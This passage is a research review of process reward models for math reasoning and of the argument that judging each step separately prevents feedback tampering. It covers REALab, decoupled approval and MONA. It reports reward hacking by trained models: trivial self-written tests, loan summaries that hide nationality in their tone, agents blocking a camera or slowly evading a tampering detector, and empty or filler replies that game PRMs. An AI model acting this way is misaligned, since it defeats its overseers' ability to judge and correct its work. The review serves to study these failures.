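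| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | Error-finding F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A large model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Majority voting, no PRM | – | 66.2% | – |

The first three rows rank in opposite order on the two tests. Of the three, the PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and the worst at picking answers. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data came last on both tests.

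The best-of-8 differences mean little, since the scores in those three rows span a single point and majority voting beat all of the PRMs. The 16-point gap in error-finding is much more reliable, but the PRM trained on human labels did not score higher in best-of-8 despite that advantage.

There is also reason to expect some reversal, because Best-of-8 counts correct final answers and a rollout label estimates the chance of reaching one, so training and test have the same target. A PRM that scores steps accurately will mark down a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step, and may then pick a tidier solution with the wrong answer.

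The results on individual datasets fit this explanation. On GSM8K, where a completer can usually reach the correct answer from a good step, the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels was the best at finding errors, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. On olympiad problems, its F1 fell to 19.4, against 50.7 for human labels. It accepted only 41% of the error-free olympiad solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 87%. We would expect this from a model that had learned to treat a low chance of success as a mistake.

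Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score. That step has the most influence on a solution's rank, whether step scores are combined by taking their product or their minimum. For four openly released PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In a ten-step solution, the figure would be 10% if every step were equally likely to score lowest. Because the final step usually just states the answer, this means the PRMs were behaving largely like ORMs.

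They were also poor at catching errors in solutions with correct final answers, which are the errors that trace error measures. Averaged over ProcessBench's four datasets, the Math-Shepherd PRM found the error in 13.9% of such solutions. A PRM that Alibaba trained on the Math-Shepherd data found it in 3.8%, and on the hardest dataset it caught about three errors out of 259. The PRM trained on PRM800K, which has human step labels, found it in 38.2%. That PRM was still far from reliable, but the gap is the clearest evidence that PRMs learned something from human step labels that they couldn't learn from the answer key.

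### Filtering out bad labels

To fix this, the team labelled each solution twice, once with rollouts and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model, judge every step. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on the large model's judgements of the full set.

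Filtering makes sense because the two methods make different mistakes. Rollouts can lead to a wrong step being labeled correct when the solution later recovers by luck, an error that a careful reader would spot. A reader can also mistakenly approve a step that looks plausible but never leads to a solution.

Zhang and colleagues then filtered a set of three million solutions down to 1.5 million. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, whereas before it there had been little difference. These are the results for the PRMs they released, with an ORM from the same model family for comparison:

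| Model | Best-of-8 | Error-finding F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRM, 7 billion parameters | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| PRM, 72 billion parameters | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| ORM, 72 billion parameters | 68.9% | 38.9 |

The smaller PRM caught 53.9% of errors behind correct answers, and the larger one 58.1%. Both now beat majority voting. So automatic labels could produce a PRM that finds errors better than one trained on PRM800K, at least with far more data and a strong judge. But the large PRM beat the ORM at picking answers by only 0.4 points, so the negative alignment tax was small, and nearly all the benefit was in checking the reasoning.

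The evidence that filtered PRMs support the 2023 claims is good for sound reasoning and modest for correct answers. A language model, rather than a person, now endorses the reasoning steps. But experts labelled the errors in ProcessBench, and without those labels nobody would have known that the filtering worked.

Xie and colleagues corrected rollout labels more directly. They used a judge model to discount successful endings that had corrected the step being labeled, like the one that changed 86 back to 96. This raised the PRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. They then retrained the PRM repeatedly, replacing labels with the PRM's own scores where the two differed sharply. F1 rose to 57.4, about the level of Alibaba's PRM trained on human labels. In best-of-8, the original PRM did worse than taking a single answer (71.5% against 72.7%). The final PRM reached 75.9%, only about the same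 as majority voting (75.8%).

Wrongly accepted steps remain a problem even after filtering. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 95% of the correct steps in another benchmark, PRMBench, but also 69% of the wrong ones. They proved that this kind of error limits best-of-N in a way that wrongly rejecting good solutions does not. Suppose a reward model either accepts or rejects each solution, a share *p* of solutions is good, and the model accepts every good solution and a share α of the bad ones. As N grows, the chance of selecting a good solution approaches

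p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 20% of solutions are good and the model accepts 30% of the bad ones, at most about 45% of the accepted solutions will be good, however many the generator produces. A model that accepted no bad solutions would approach 100% accuracy as the generator produced more, even if it rejected some good ones.

Agrawal and colleagues used the human labels in PRM800K to train a PRM on pairs of steps, so that it would score the good step above the bad one. They generated more pairs automatically by taking a later step from the same solution and labelling it a bad continuation at an earlier point. The share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench fell from 69% to 47%. Their method keeps some of the human judgement but changes what "bad" means, since a true statement now counts as bad if it comes too early.

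Some methods reserve human annotators for difficult cases. ActPRM, described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), asks them only when the automatic signals are uncertain. That could preserve a limited form of human endorsement, though only for the steps people see.

### Labels from logic

Symbolic tools avoid confusing correctness with later success because they test whether a step follows from what came before. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* gives an example with three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The first step concludes B from "A implies B" and A. The solver Z3 checks this by assuming that B is false and finds a contradiction, so the step is valid. The second step concludes C but cites only B and "A implies B". Assuming that C is false produces no contradiction, so this step is invalid, even though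 C is true and the final answer is right. Labeling by rollouts would almost certainly have marked it correct.

The resulting dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, and half of the steps are wrong. Training on it also helped with mathematics written in ordinary prose. On ProcessBench, the chance that a Qwen-based PRM scored a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from about 76% to 86%. Accuracy in picking answers rose less, from 64.8% to 66.2% on average across four mathematics benchmarks.

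These labels have the strongest claim to reflect sound reasoning, but the standard they set differs slightly from the one people endorse. One of the trained PRMs lowered its score for a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which most human labellers would have accepted because it didn't harm the solution.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start with a valid chain of logic and insert an error. A symbolic prover confirms that the altered step doesn't follow, then recomputes the later steps as if that step were true. This gives the position of the first error without any labelling. The method improved best-of-8 selection on logic problems but transferred weakly to mathematics. F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2, still below that of the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

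Even perfect labels wouldn't make a perfect PRM. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a PRM is still a learned judge and proposes using programmatic checks as the reward instead, though this works only where someone can write the check.

### Labels without step supervision

An alternative to rollout labels that needs less computation uses the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score a step by how much it favours the correct answer over plausible wrong ones. Compared with rollouts, this cut labelling time by 84% and generated text by 98%, and accuracy improved. But the target still comes from the answer key, so the method can improve answers and make credit assignment more efficient without matching human approval any more closely.

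Other researchers have removed the answer key as well. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step many times and combines the verdicts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* marks the steps of a solution with plus and minus signs and uses a language model to score how plausible each arrangement of signs is. It scores several solutions together because the model judges better with other examples in view. At first, the score could become very high whenever the first error was marked in the same position in every solution, regardless of where the errors really were, so the method needed a correction.

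The unsupervised PRM averaged an F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench. In best-of-8, it picked correct answers 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on the same solutions with human labels. All ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. These results support using a PRM trained without labels to select correct answers, but whether it favors sound reasoning depends on how good the original model already was at mathematics.

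In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model that reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Training on only 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. It beat every trained PRM in the comparison, including Alibaba's largest, though OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached 87.9 without being trained for the task.

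In DeepMind's study, too, an ORM had learned to recognize bad steps from final answers alone. Fan and colleagues give a condition for when this should happen. The information that the model's written reasoning contains about the steps must be at least

H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

Here D is whether the final answer is right, R is the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts reasoning, and Y is the set of true step labels. The first term is the uncertainty about D at the start, the second is the uncertainty due to the model's remaining error rate, and the third is the uncertainty about D that would remain if the model also had the true step labels. Suppose D is equally likely to be right or wrong at the start (1 bit), the model ends up wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels fully determine D (0 bits). Then the reasoning must contain at least 0.53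 bits of information about the step labels.

If the model can guess the verdict at a glance, the first term is close to zero and the guarantee disappears. Something like this seems to have happened with an older Qwen model, whose verdicts kept improving during training while its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Written reasoning was also essential. A version that gave only labels gained 0.7 points of F1, while the same model gained 13.9 when it reasoned first.

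There is therefore strong evidence that the method checks steps well, but none of human endorsement. Its gain in picking answers was again small. The best-of-8 score rose from 72.8% to 73.3%, while F1 rose by almost 25 points. The method also worked less well outside mathematics. On tasks where an AI agent searches for information or uses software, training improved how well it located first errors by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. Agents often fail by leaving something out, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

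## Why judging each step separately was expected to prevent tampering with feedback

Uesato and colleagues made a safety argument for process supervision that depends less on how well the PRM judges steps than on which actions get credit for its scores. In their example, an assistant interacts repeatedly with the same users. If training rewards it for total user satisfaction, it can get more reward by nudging users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, such as more predictable ones. This is tampering because the assistant changes the people who give the feedback instead of serving them better.

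If users rate each action on its own, the assistant might still do things that change its users, but the change comes too late to affect the rating of the action that caused it. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the action for its influence on users.

Uesato and colleagues argued that one alternative to judging each step separately, continuing to reward user satisfaction while penalizing tampering, works only for tampering that somebody can detect. It would be hard to measure whether a system had shifted its users' preferences, and a series of harmless-looking decisions could add up to a large effect.

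### Separate and summed scores

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't treat actions separately. If rᵢ is the reward at step i, it favours the action at that step with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Judging each step separately amounts to setting γ to 0, so only rᵢ matters.

Suppose a task has two steps, and in the first an AI system can either do honest work or interfere with how the second will be scored:

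| First step | Score for step 1 | Score for step 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tampering | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When each step is judged separately, the honest first step scores 1 and the tampering step scores 0, so training favors honesty. If training adds up the scores along each path, the tampering path totals 3 and the honest path 2, so training favors tampering. With a discount factor γ, the honest path is worth 1 + γ and the tampering path 3γ, so training favors tampering whenever γ is above one half. The judge gives the same scores in every case, including a correct 0 for the tampering step. Feedback on steps is therefore not enough to remove the incentive to tamper, because a standard training algorithm can still credit the first step with the inflated score for the second.

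DeepMind's mathematics training kept the steps separate. The team used the PRM to pick the best of 96 candidates for a step before any later steps existed, so later scores could not affect the choice. The team also kept the PRM fixed throughout this training, so nothing the generator wrote could change it.

When developers feed step scores into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it usually sums them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warned in *MONA*, a 2025 DeepMind paper, that summing them rewards a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome score, which doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. In a discussion of the work, a co-author called step feedback and not passing rewards back in time "semi-orthogonal", meaning that a developer can have the first without the second.

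The same table can illustrate a drawback of separate judgement. Suppose the second row describes useful preparation, such as reading a long contract before answering a question about it. The reading earns nothing by itself but makes a much better answer possible. Separate judgement would reject it, just as it rejected tampering, unless the judge gave it credit in advance for being useful. If that credit were two points, the preparation would win by 2 to 1. The judge can't tell preparation from tampering by the scores alone, so a system trained this way depends on the judge's foresight.

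### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues referred readers to two DeepMind papers from 2020 for a formal version of the argument. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) pointed out that reinforcement learning research normally assumes the agent receives its true reward. They built a simulated 3D world without that guarantee. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

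Judging each step separately doesn't protect against an action that alters its own score, such as moving a block just before the agent reads the reward. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to address this, building on AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea of agents that choose whatever action their overseer would most approve of. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same distribution. It carries out one, and the judge evaluates the other.

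Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) the judge's true approval of it, and c the amount that tampering adds to the feedback. The agent receives δ(k) + c, and the average training update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

Here π(k) is the probability of drawing k, E means an average, and ∇log π(k) is the change to the model that would make k more likely. The split on the right is possible because c depends on the action the agent carried out, which it drew independently of k. The last factor is zero because probabilities must add up to 1, which makes the changes that favor each action cancel out when weighted by how often the agent draws that action. The tampering term therefore disappears, and the average update is the same as it would be with honest feedback.

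The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback for every possible question by the same amount. This assumption fails for what the paper calls "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only for questions about themselves. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. The researchers thought their assumption was too strong for many real settings.

They tested the idea in REALab on a task in which the agent collects small apples, then unlocks a door to reach a large one. These are some of the results:

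| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Separate approval of each action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for agents trained with policy gradients, the method in the equation. With another method, Q-learning, tampering fell from 26% under separate approval to 12% under decoupled approval. The agents with separate approval tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples.

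The detector's failure supports the argument against relying on penalties. The detector had caught nearly every episode in which an earlier agent tampered, but the new agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

The large drop from 78% may not be due to separate judgement alone. The approval agents were assigned credit differently, but they also had an unusually good judge, a neural network trained with rewards that the agent couldn't alter. The comparison between separate and decoupled approval is fairer because both used the same judge.

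### A direct test with language models

The mathematics experiments of 2022 and 2023 couldn't test whether judging each step separately prevents tampering. A model solving a word problem can't change the answer key or influence the people who will label its next solution. At most, it can exploit errors in the PRM. The low rates of wrong steps that DeepMind reported are therefore not evidence about tampering. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was too limited for studying some safety problems.

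The closest direct test is *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Myopic optimization means judging each step separately, as described above, and non-myopic approval is a score for how useful the judge expects an action to be later. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to make tampering or similar reward hacking possible. In each comparison, both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

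In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

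In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and made near-perfect decisions. With MONA, its accuracy was about the highest possible without using nationality.

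A separate model penalized any mention of nationality in these summaries, but that penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that it rewarded such mentions, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality.

In the third environment, a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box for extra reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated from DeepMind's released data that one ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

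In the programming environment, MONA had a negative alignment tax when measured by the separate tests and a positive one when measured by the reward used in training. But the researchers had chosen tasks where maximizing the reward leads to bad results. They expect MONA to reduce performance where the reward is reliable, because it won't teach a model strategies whose value the judge can't foresee. Their example is a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that top players at first took for a blunder. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and they hadn't measured how much it reduces performance on ordinary tasks.

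The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, a model could write code that checks for each test input and returns the expected output. Smaller steps give the judge less to miss, but they also require more foresight, since a useful step's benefit is more likely to come later.

The judge in the grid experiments was also unrealistically good, because its approval came from a known solution to the task. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers that estimated whether an action was part of intended or hacking behaviour. In the best run the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails so often has little opportunity to hack. Heath's runs were at least 300 times shorter than DeepMind's, and longer training could have improved performance or brought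 the hacking back. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from, whereas MONA's appeal is that nobody has to recognize the hack.

### When the judge relies on outcomes

The argument holds only if a step's reward does not depend on its later effects, but a judge can take those effects into account when scoring the step. Uesato and colleagues noted that a person evaluating a step may be deferring to an evaluation of its outcome.

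In the two-step example, suppose the judge scores the first step by forecasting the total reward. A good forecaster who foresees the tampering will predict 3 for that path and 2 for the honest one, so judging each step separately still leads to tampering. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of this in which the overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well each loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why it was good. A forecast is safe only if the judge credits progress toward the intended goal, by means the judge understands, rather than the score itself.

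Basing approval on the observed outcome is even riskier. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval score. The hacking returned, with the model learning to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would use nationality without any explicit mention of it.

This is a problem for rollout labels, which score steps in much the same way. Farquhar and colleagues list *Math-Shepherd* among the methods that their approach rules out. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that approval must not include "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes". A PRM trained on such labels could still help choose answers, but the argument about tampering wouldn't apply to it.

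A judge could also learn from outcomes in earlier rounds, a case that the *MONA* experiments didn't cover. Suppose the judge gives the tampering step a score of 0 in the first round, sees that the run ended with a score of 3, and concludes that steps of this kind are better than they look. In the next round, the judge gives such a step a score of 2, which is higher than the honest step's score. The final score from the earlier run has now affected the first step's reward through the judge's memory, even though no reward passed backward within a run. At the extreme, a judge who always watches the whole run and passes the final reward back is doing ordinary reinforcement learning by hand.

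The early process reward models also relied partly on outcomes, since DeepMind's started as a copy of an outcome reward model and OpenAI's labellers saw the correct answers. This did little harm in mathematics, where the answer key was reliable and the generator couldn't change it. For an assistant that can influence its users, relying on outcomes in the same way would weaken the protection that judging steps separately was supposed to provide.

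## Whether models learn to game a process reward model

A generator can get a higher score from a PRM by reasoning better or by exploiting the PRM's mistakes. The safety half of OpenAI's claim implies that scoring individual steps makes exploitation harder. OpenAI's experiments provide little evidence on this, because the team used its PRM only to select among the generator's solutions.

### Gaming by selection

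Best-of-N sampling can exploit a reward model's errors even though the generator never changes. A larger sample contains more correct solutions but also more wrong ones that score well, and the system keeps the highest-scoring solution whether or not it is correct. If accuracy falls as N grows, the extra samples are replacing correct selections with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Lightman and colleagues saw a small fall of this kind on the easiest fifth of the MATH test problems, where their ORM's choices got slightly worse as the number of samples increased. The ORM must have scored some wrong solutions above correct ones. The PRM's choices from the same samples did not get worse.

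That result favours the PRM, but step labels may not be the reason. OpenAI's labellers had mostly marked convincing wrong solutions, the kind best-of-N would wrongly select, so the PRM had trained on corrections to its own worst mistakes. The ORM trained on random samples, which would rarely have been wrong on easy problems, so it had little chance to learn to recognise convincing mistakes. The ORM might have been just as robust if it had trained on similar corrections.

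The PRM also missed some small errors in otherwise orderly solutions. In one, the generator had to simplify −16x + 48x − 4x² = 12x. It moved the 12x to the left but also kept it on the right, then subtracted it a second time and got x = 2 instead of 5. In another, the generator had to find how many digits repeat in the decimal form of 31/11111, and it left out the leading zeros of the repeating block, 00279.

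Training puts much more pressure on a reward model than best-of-N selection does. If a generator writes a reply with probability p, the chance that it appears among N samples is at most N × p, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as likely. Suppose a generator responds to a problem with "Thank you." once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives this a perfect score. With 1,860 samples, best-of-N would select this reply less than 0.2% of the time.

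In reinforcement learning, increases in a reply's odds compound. Once training has sampled the reply "Thank you.", about 145 updates that each raised its odds by 10% would take them from one in a million to even. Real updates are less regular, but generators have learned to give this reply.

### Early successes

The first attempts to train generators with step rewards went fairly well. In 2022, DeepMind's generator improved when trained with a PRM. A year later, the Math-Shepherd team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using rewards from a PRM trained on rollout labels. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO training algorithm, reported that step rewards worked better than outcome rewards.

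PRIME, a method from 2025, trains a reward model on final answers, without step labels, in a form that also yields a reward for each part of a solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the PRIME model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the base model and 48.3% for the paper's own training with only an answer key. PRIME clearly improved on the base model, but on these figures it was hardly better than training with the answer key alone, and PRIME also relied heavily on that key.

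### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

DeepSeek, whose researchers had helped to develop Math-Shepherd, decided against PRMs for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling is difficult to scale up.
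- Introducing a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the whole process.

The paper gives no results from the failed PRM experiments, so readers can't tell how large the PRM was or what the generator learned to do. "Inevitably" is also stronger than the evidence, because the paper supports it by citing a study of reward models trained on preferences. DeepSeek added that its failures don't mean the approach can't work, and that PRMs are good at reranking a generator's best responses.

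DeepSeek avoided all learned reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had seen generators exploit them in large-scale training. It used fixed rules instead, giving equal weight to whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests, and to whether the response followed the required format. Under these rules, R1-Zero, the version trained entirely by reinforcement learning, improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%.

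This is a problem for the claim of a negative alignment tax, which OpenAI based on a comparison between two learned reward models. In large-scale training, the main alternative to a PRM was checking final answers against an answer key. This takes little compute and has no learned weaknesses to exploit, although it does reward lucky guesses. DeepSeek concluded that the advantages of a PRM were too small to justify the extra compute.

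### High scores for wrong or empty solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) published the kind of detail that DeepSeek had left out. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2024 AIME problems, using GRPO with PRM scores as the only reward, and tracked its accuracy separately.

The experiment used two open PRMs. One, a small model from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of success, so a solution's score was its last step's score. The other, the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, looks for the first wrong step, so a solution's score was its lowest step score.

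With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the higher scores came from better reasoning or a more pleasing style. They took the trained generator's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME and reworded them without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions to 2025 AIME problems | Average PRM score |
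| --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain to style, because rewording the solutions removed 0.169 of the 0.395. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better mathematics, since accuracy had barely changed. They describe the trained generator's solutions as elaborate but flawed, and rewording a solution would leave its elaborate working in place.

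When a generator was trained against Alibaba's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to answer with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake for the PRM to penalize. The generator gamed Alibaba's PRM even though that PRM had been much better at locating errors than one trained on OpenAI's human labels.

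The experiment made gaming unusually likely. A model this small solves almost no AIME problems, so there were hardly any correct solutions to reinforce, and the PRM mostly ranked wrong solutions against each other. A stronger generator might have improved at mathematics before learning to game the PRM.

However, generators that can solve many of their training problems have collapsed in the same way. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes training three Qwen generators on the harder MATH problems with two PRMs. Both PRMs started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and learned from the solutions in PRM800K, but only one of them used the human labels. These are the results when the PRM supplied the whole reward:

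| Generator | PRM trained on human labels | PRM trained without labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed around step 30 | Collapsed around step 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed before step 50 | No sign of gaming |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred steps | No sign of gaming |

With the PRM trained on human labels, all three generators ended up writing empty or extremely short replies, such as a couple of line breaks, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. The Qwen2.5-7B generator gamed the unsupervised PRM more mildly, by writing one correct step and stopping. Asked to add up the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it only split the equation into the cases 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and scored 0.99.

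The labels seem to have caused the difference. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained a PRM in the ordinary way but replaced the human labels with the unsupervised PRM's judgements. The empty replies disappeared, and the generator instead gamed this PRM by writing the full solution as one long step. In this comparison, the PRM trained on human labels was easier to exploit, although OpenAI had presented human judgement of steps as the safeguard.

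Cheng and colleagues had already seen empty replies in 2025, along with "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." They also explained why a PRM might reward them. A PRM of this type scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Thank you." would be a harmless opening to a solution, and it gets the same score when nothing follows it. The PRM therefore penalizes errors in what the generator writes but doesn't penalize it for leaving out an answer.

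OpenAI's labelling rules would not have prevented this, because harmless remarks counted as neutral and the scoring formula treated neutral steps as positive. Even a PRM that learned those rules perfectly could give a very high score to a reply that solves nothing. This rarely happens in best-of-N, because a generator that always attempts the question hardly ever writes such a reply.

### A judge of whole solutions

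A judge that reads the entire solution can detect a missing answer, but a generator can still game it. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with grades from a judge model. They call the judge a PRM, although it gives a single grade to the whole solution: 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for minor issues and 0 for a fatal flaw. The judge also received a reference solution.

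Accuracy on olympiad problems rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. Then the solutions became much longer, because longer ones earned higher grades. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average grade approached a perfect 1. By the end, the generator was writing memorized filler unrelated to the question.

Tan and colleagues think that the judge's occasional mistakes started a feedback loop. Suppose seven of eight sampled solutions get 0 and the eighth, which is long and wrong, gets 0.5. GRPO compares solutions within the group, so it treats the eighth as a clear success and makes similar solutions more likely. The next samples then include more long solutions, which give the judge more chances to make the same mistake.

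When comparing these failures with the early successes, it matters when in training each model was scored. If Tan and colleagues had stopped at step 300, they could have reported a large gain and no gaming. Cheng and colleagues reported scores for the best saved version of each generator, so a run that later collapsed can still appear in their results as an improvement. A good score after a short run is therefore weak evidence that a PRM will resist gaming in a longer one.

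### Stress tests

Stress tests can reveal some of these weaknesses before anyone trains a generator. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) altered 4,687 solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged, then checked whether five PRMs' scores changed. The changes added steps that restated or rechecked earlier work, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted confident phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

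The PRMs had different weaknesses. Adding the extra steps raised the score from Alibaba's PRM by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. The Math-Shepherd PRM was most sensitive to reordering, which lowered the correlation between its scores and correctness by 0.152, a large drop given that the correlation was only 0.381 on unaltered solutions. Confident phrases also distorted scores.

The effect of padding depends partly on how a system combines step scores. Shihab and colleagues show that if the solution's score is the average of k steps, adding m steps changes it by

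m / (k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old steps)

For example, if five steps average 0.6 and a generator adds five restatements that score 0.9 each, the solution's score rises to 0.75. With the product or minimum, an extra step can't raise the score directly, though it may change how the PRM scores later steps.

Tiwari and colleagues ran similar checks, and Alibaba's PRM did poorly on a basic one. When they deleted the question, its score for the solution fell by only 0.07 on average. This fits its later behaviour in training, where it gave the maximum score to a sentence that could introduce the solution to any problem.

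But a PRM can pass such tests and still fail in training. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changed either PRM family's scores, which suggested that style had little effect on them. Yet the generator trained against the Skywork PRM found a style that raised the score by 0.169 points. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the stress test used a larger Skywork PRM than the training experiment did. Still, training can find weaknesses that researchers didn't think to test with a fixed set of edits.

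### Minimum instead of summed rewards

Cheng and colleagues traced the fastest collapses to the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen generators. In the standard method, a step gets credit for its own reward plus all later rewards. They replaced this sum with the lowest reward from that step onward, and gave no credit or blame to steps after the worst one. Here is how the two methods treat a four-step solution with an error in step 3:

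| Step | PRM reward | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Plan | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2. Set up the equation | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3. Solve it wrongly | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4. State the answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the plan more likely and the attempt to solve the equation less likely, even though the solution is wrong. A generator can exploit this by planning without solving anything. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the problem was to add three trigonometric terms. The generator wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculated a number.

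With the minimum, a good plan can't make up for a later error, and extra steps can't increase the total. To implement this, they multiplied each reward rᵢ by a weight before adding them up as usual:

exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest reward, so the sum is close to the minimum. They set T to 0.1.

With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the generator's average benchmark score was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the same generator reached 49.3% using the PRM alone, slightly better than the 48.3% from training with an answer key, and it needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH. In this experiment, process supervision had a small negative alignment tax compared with outcome supervision.

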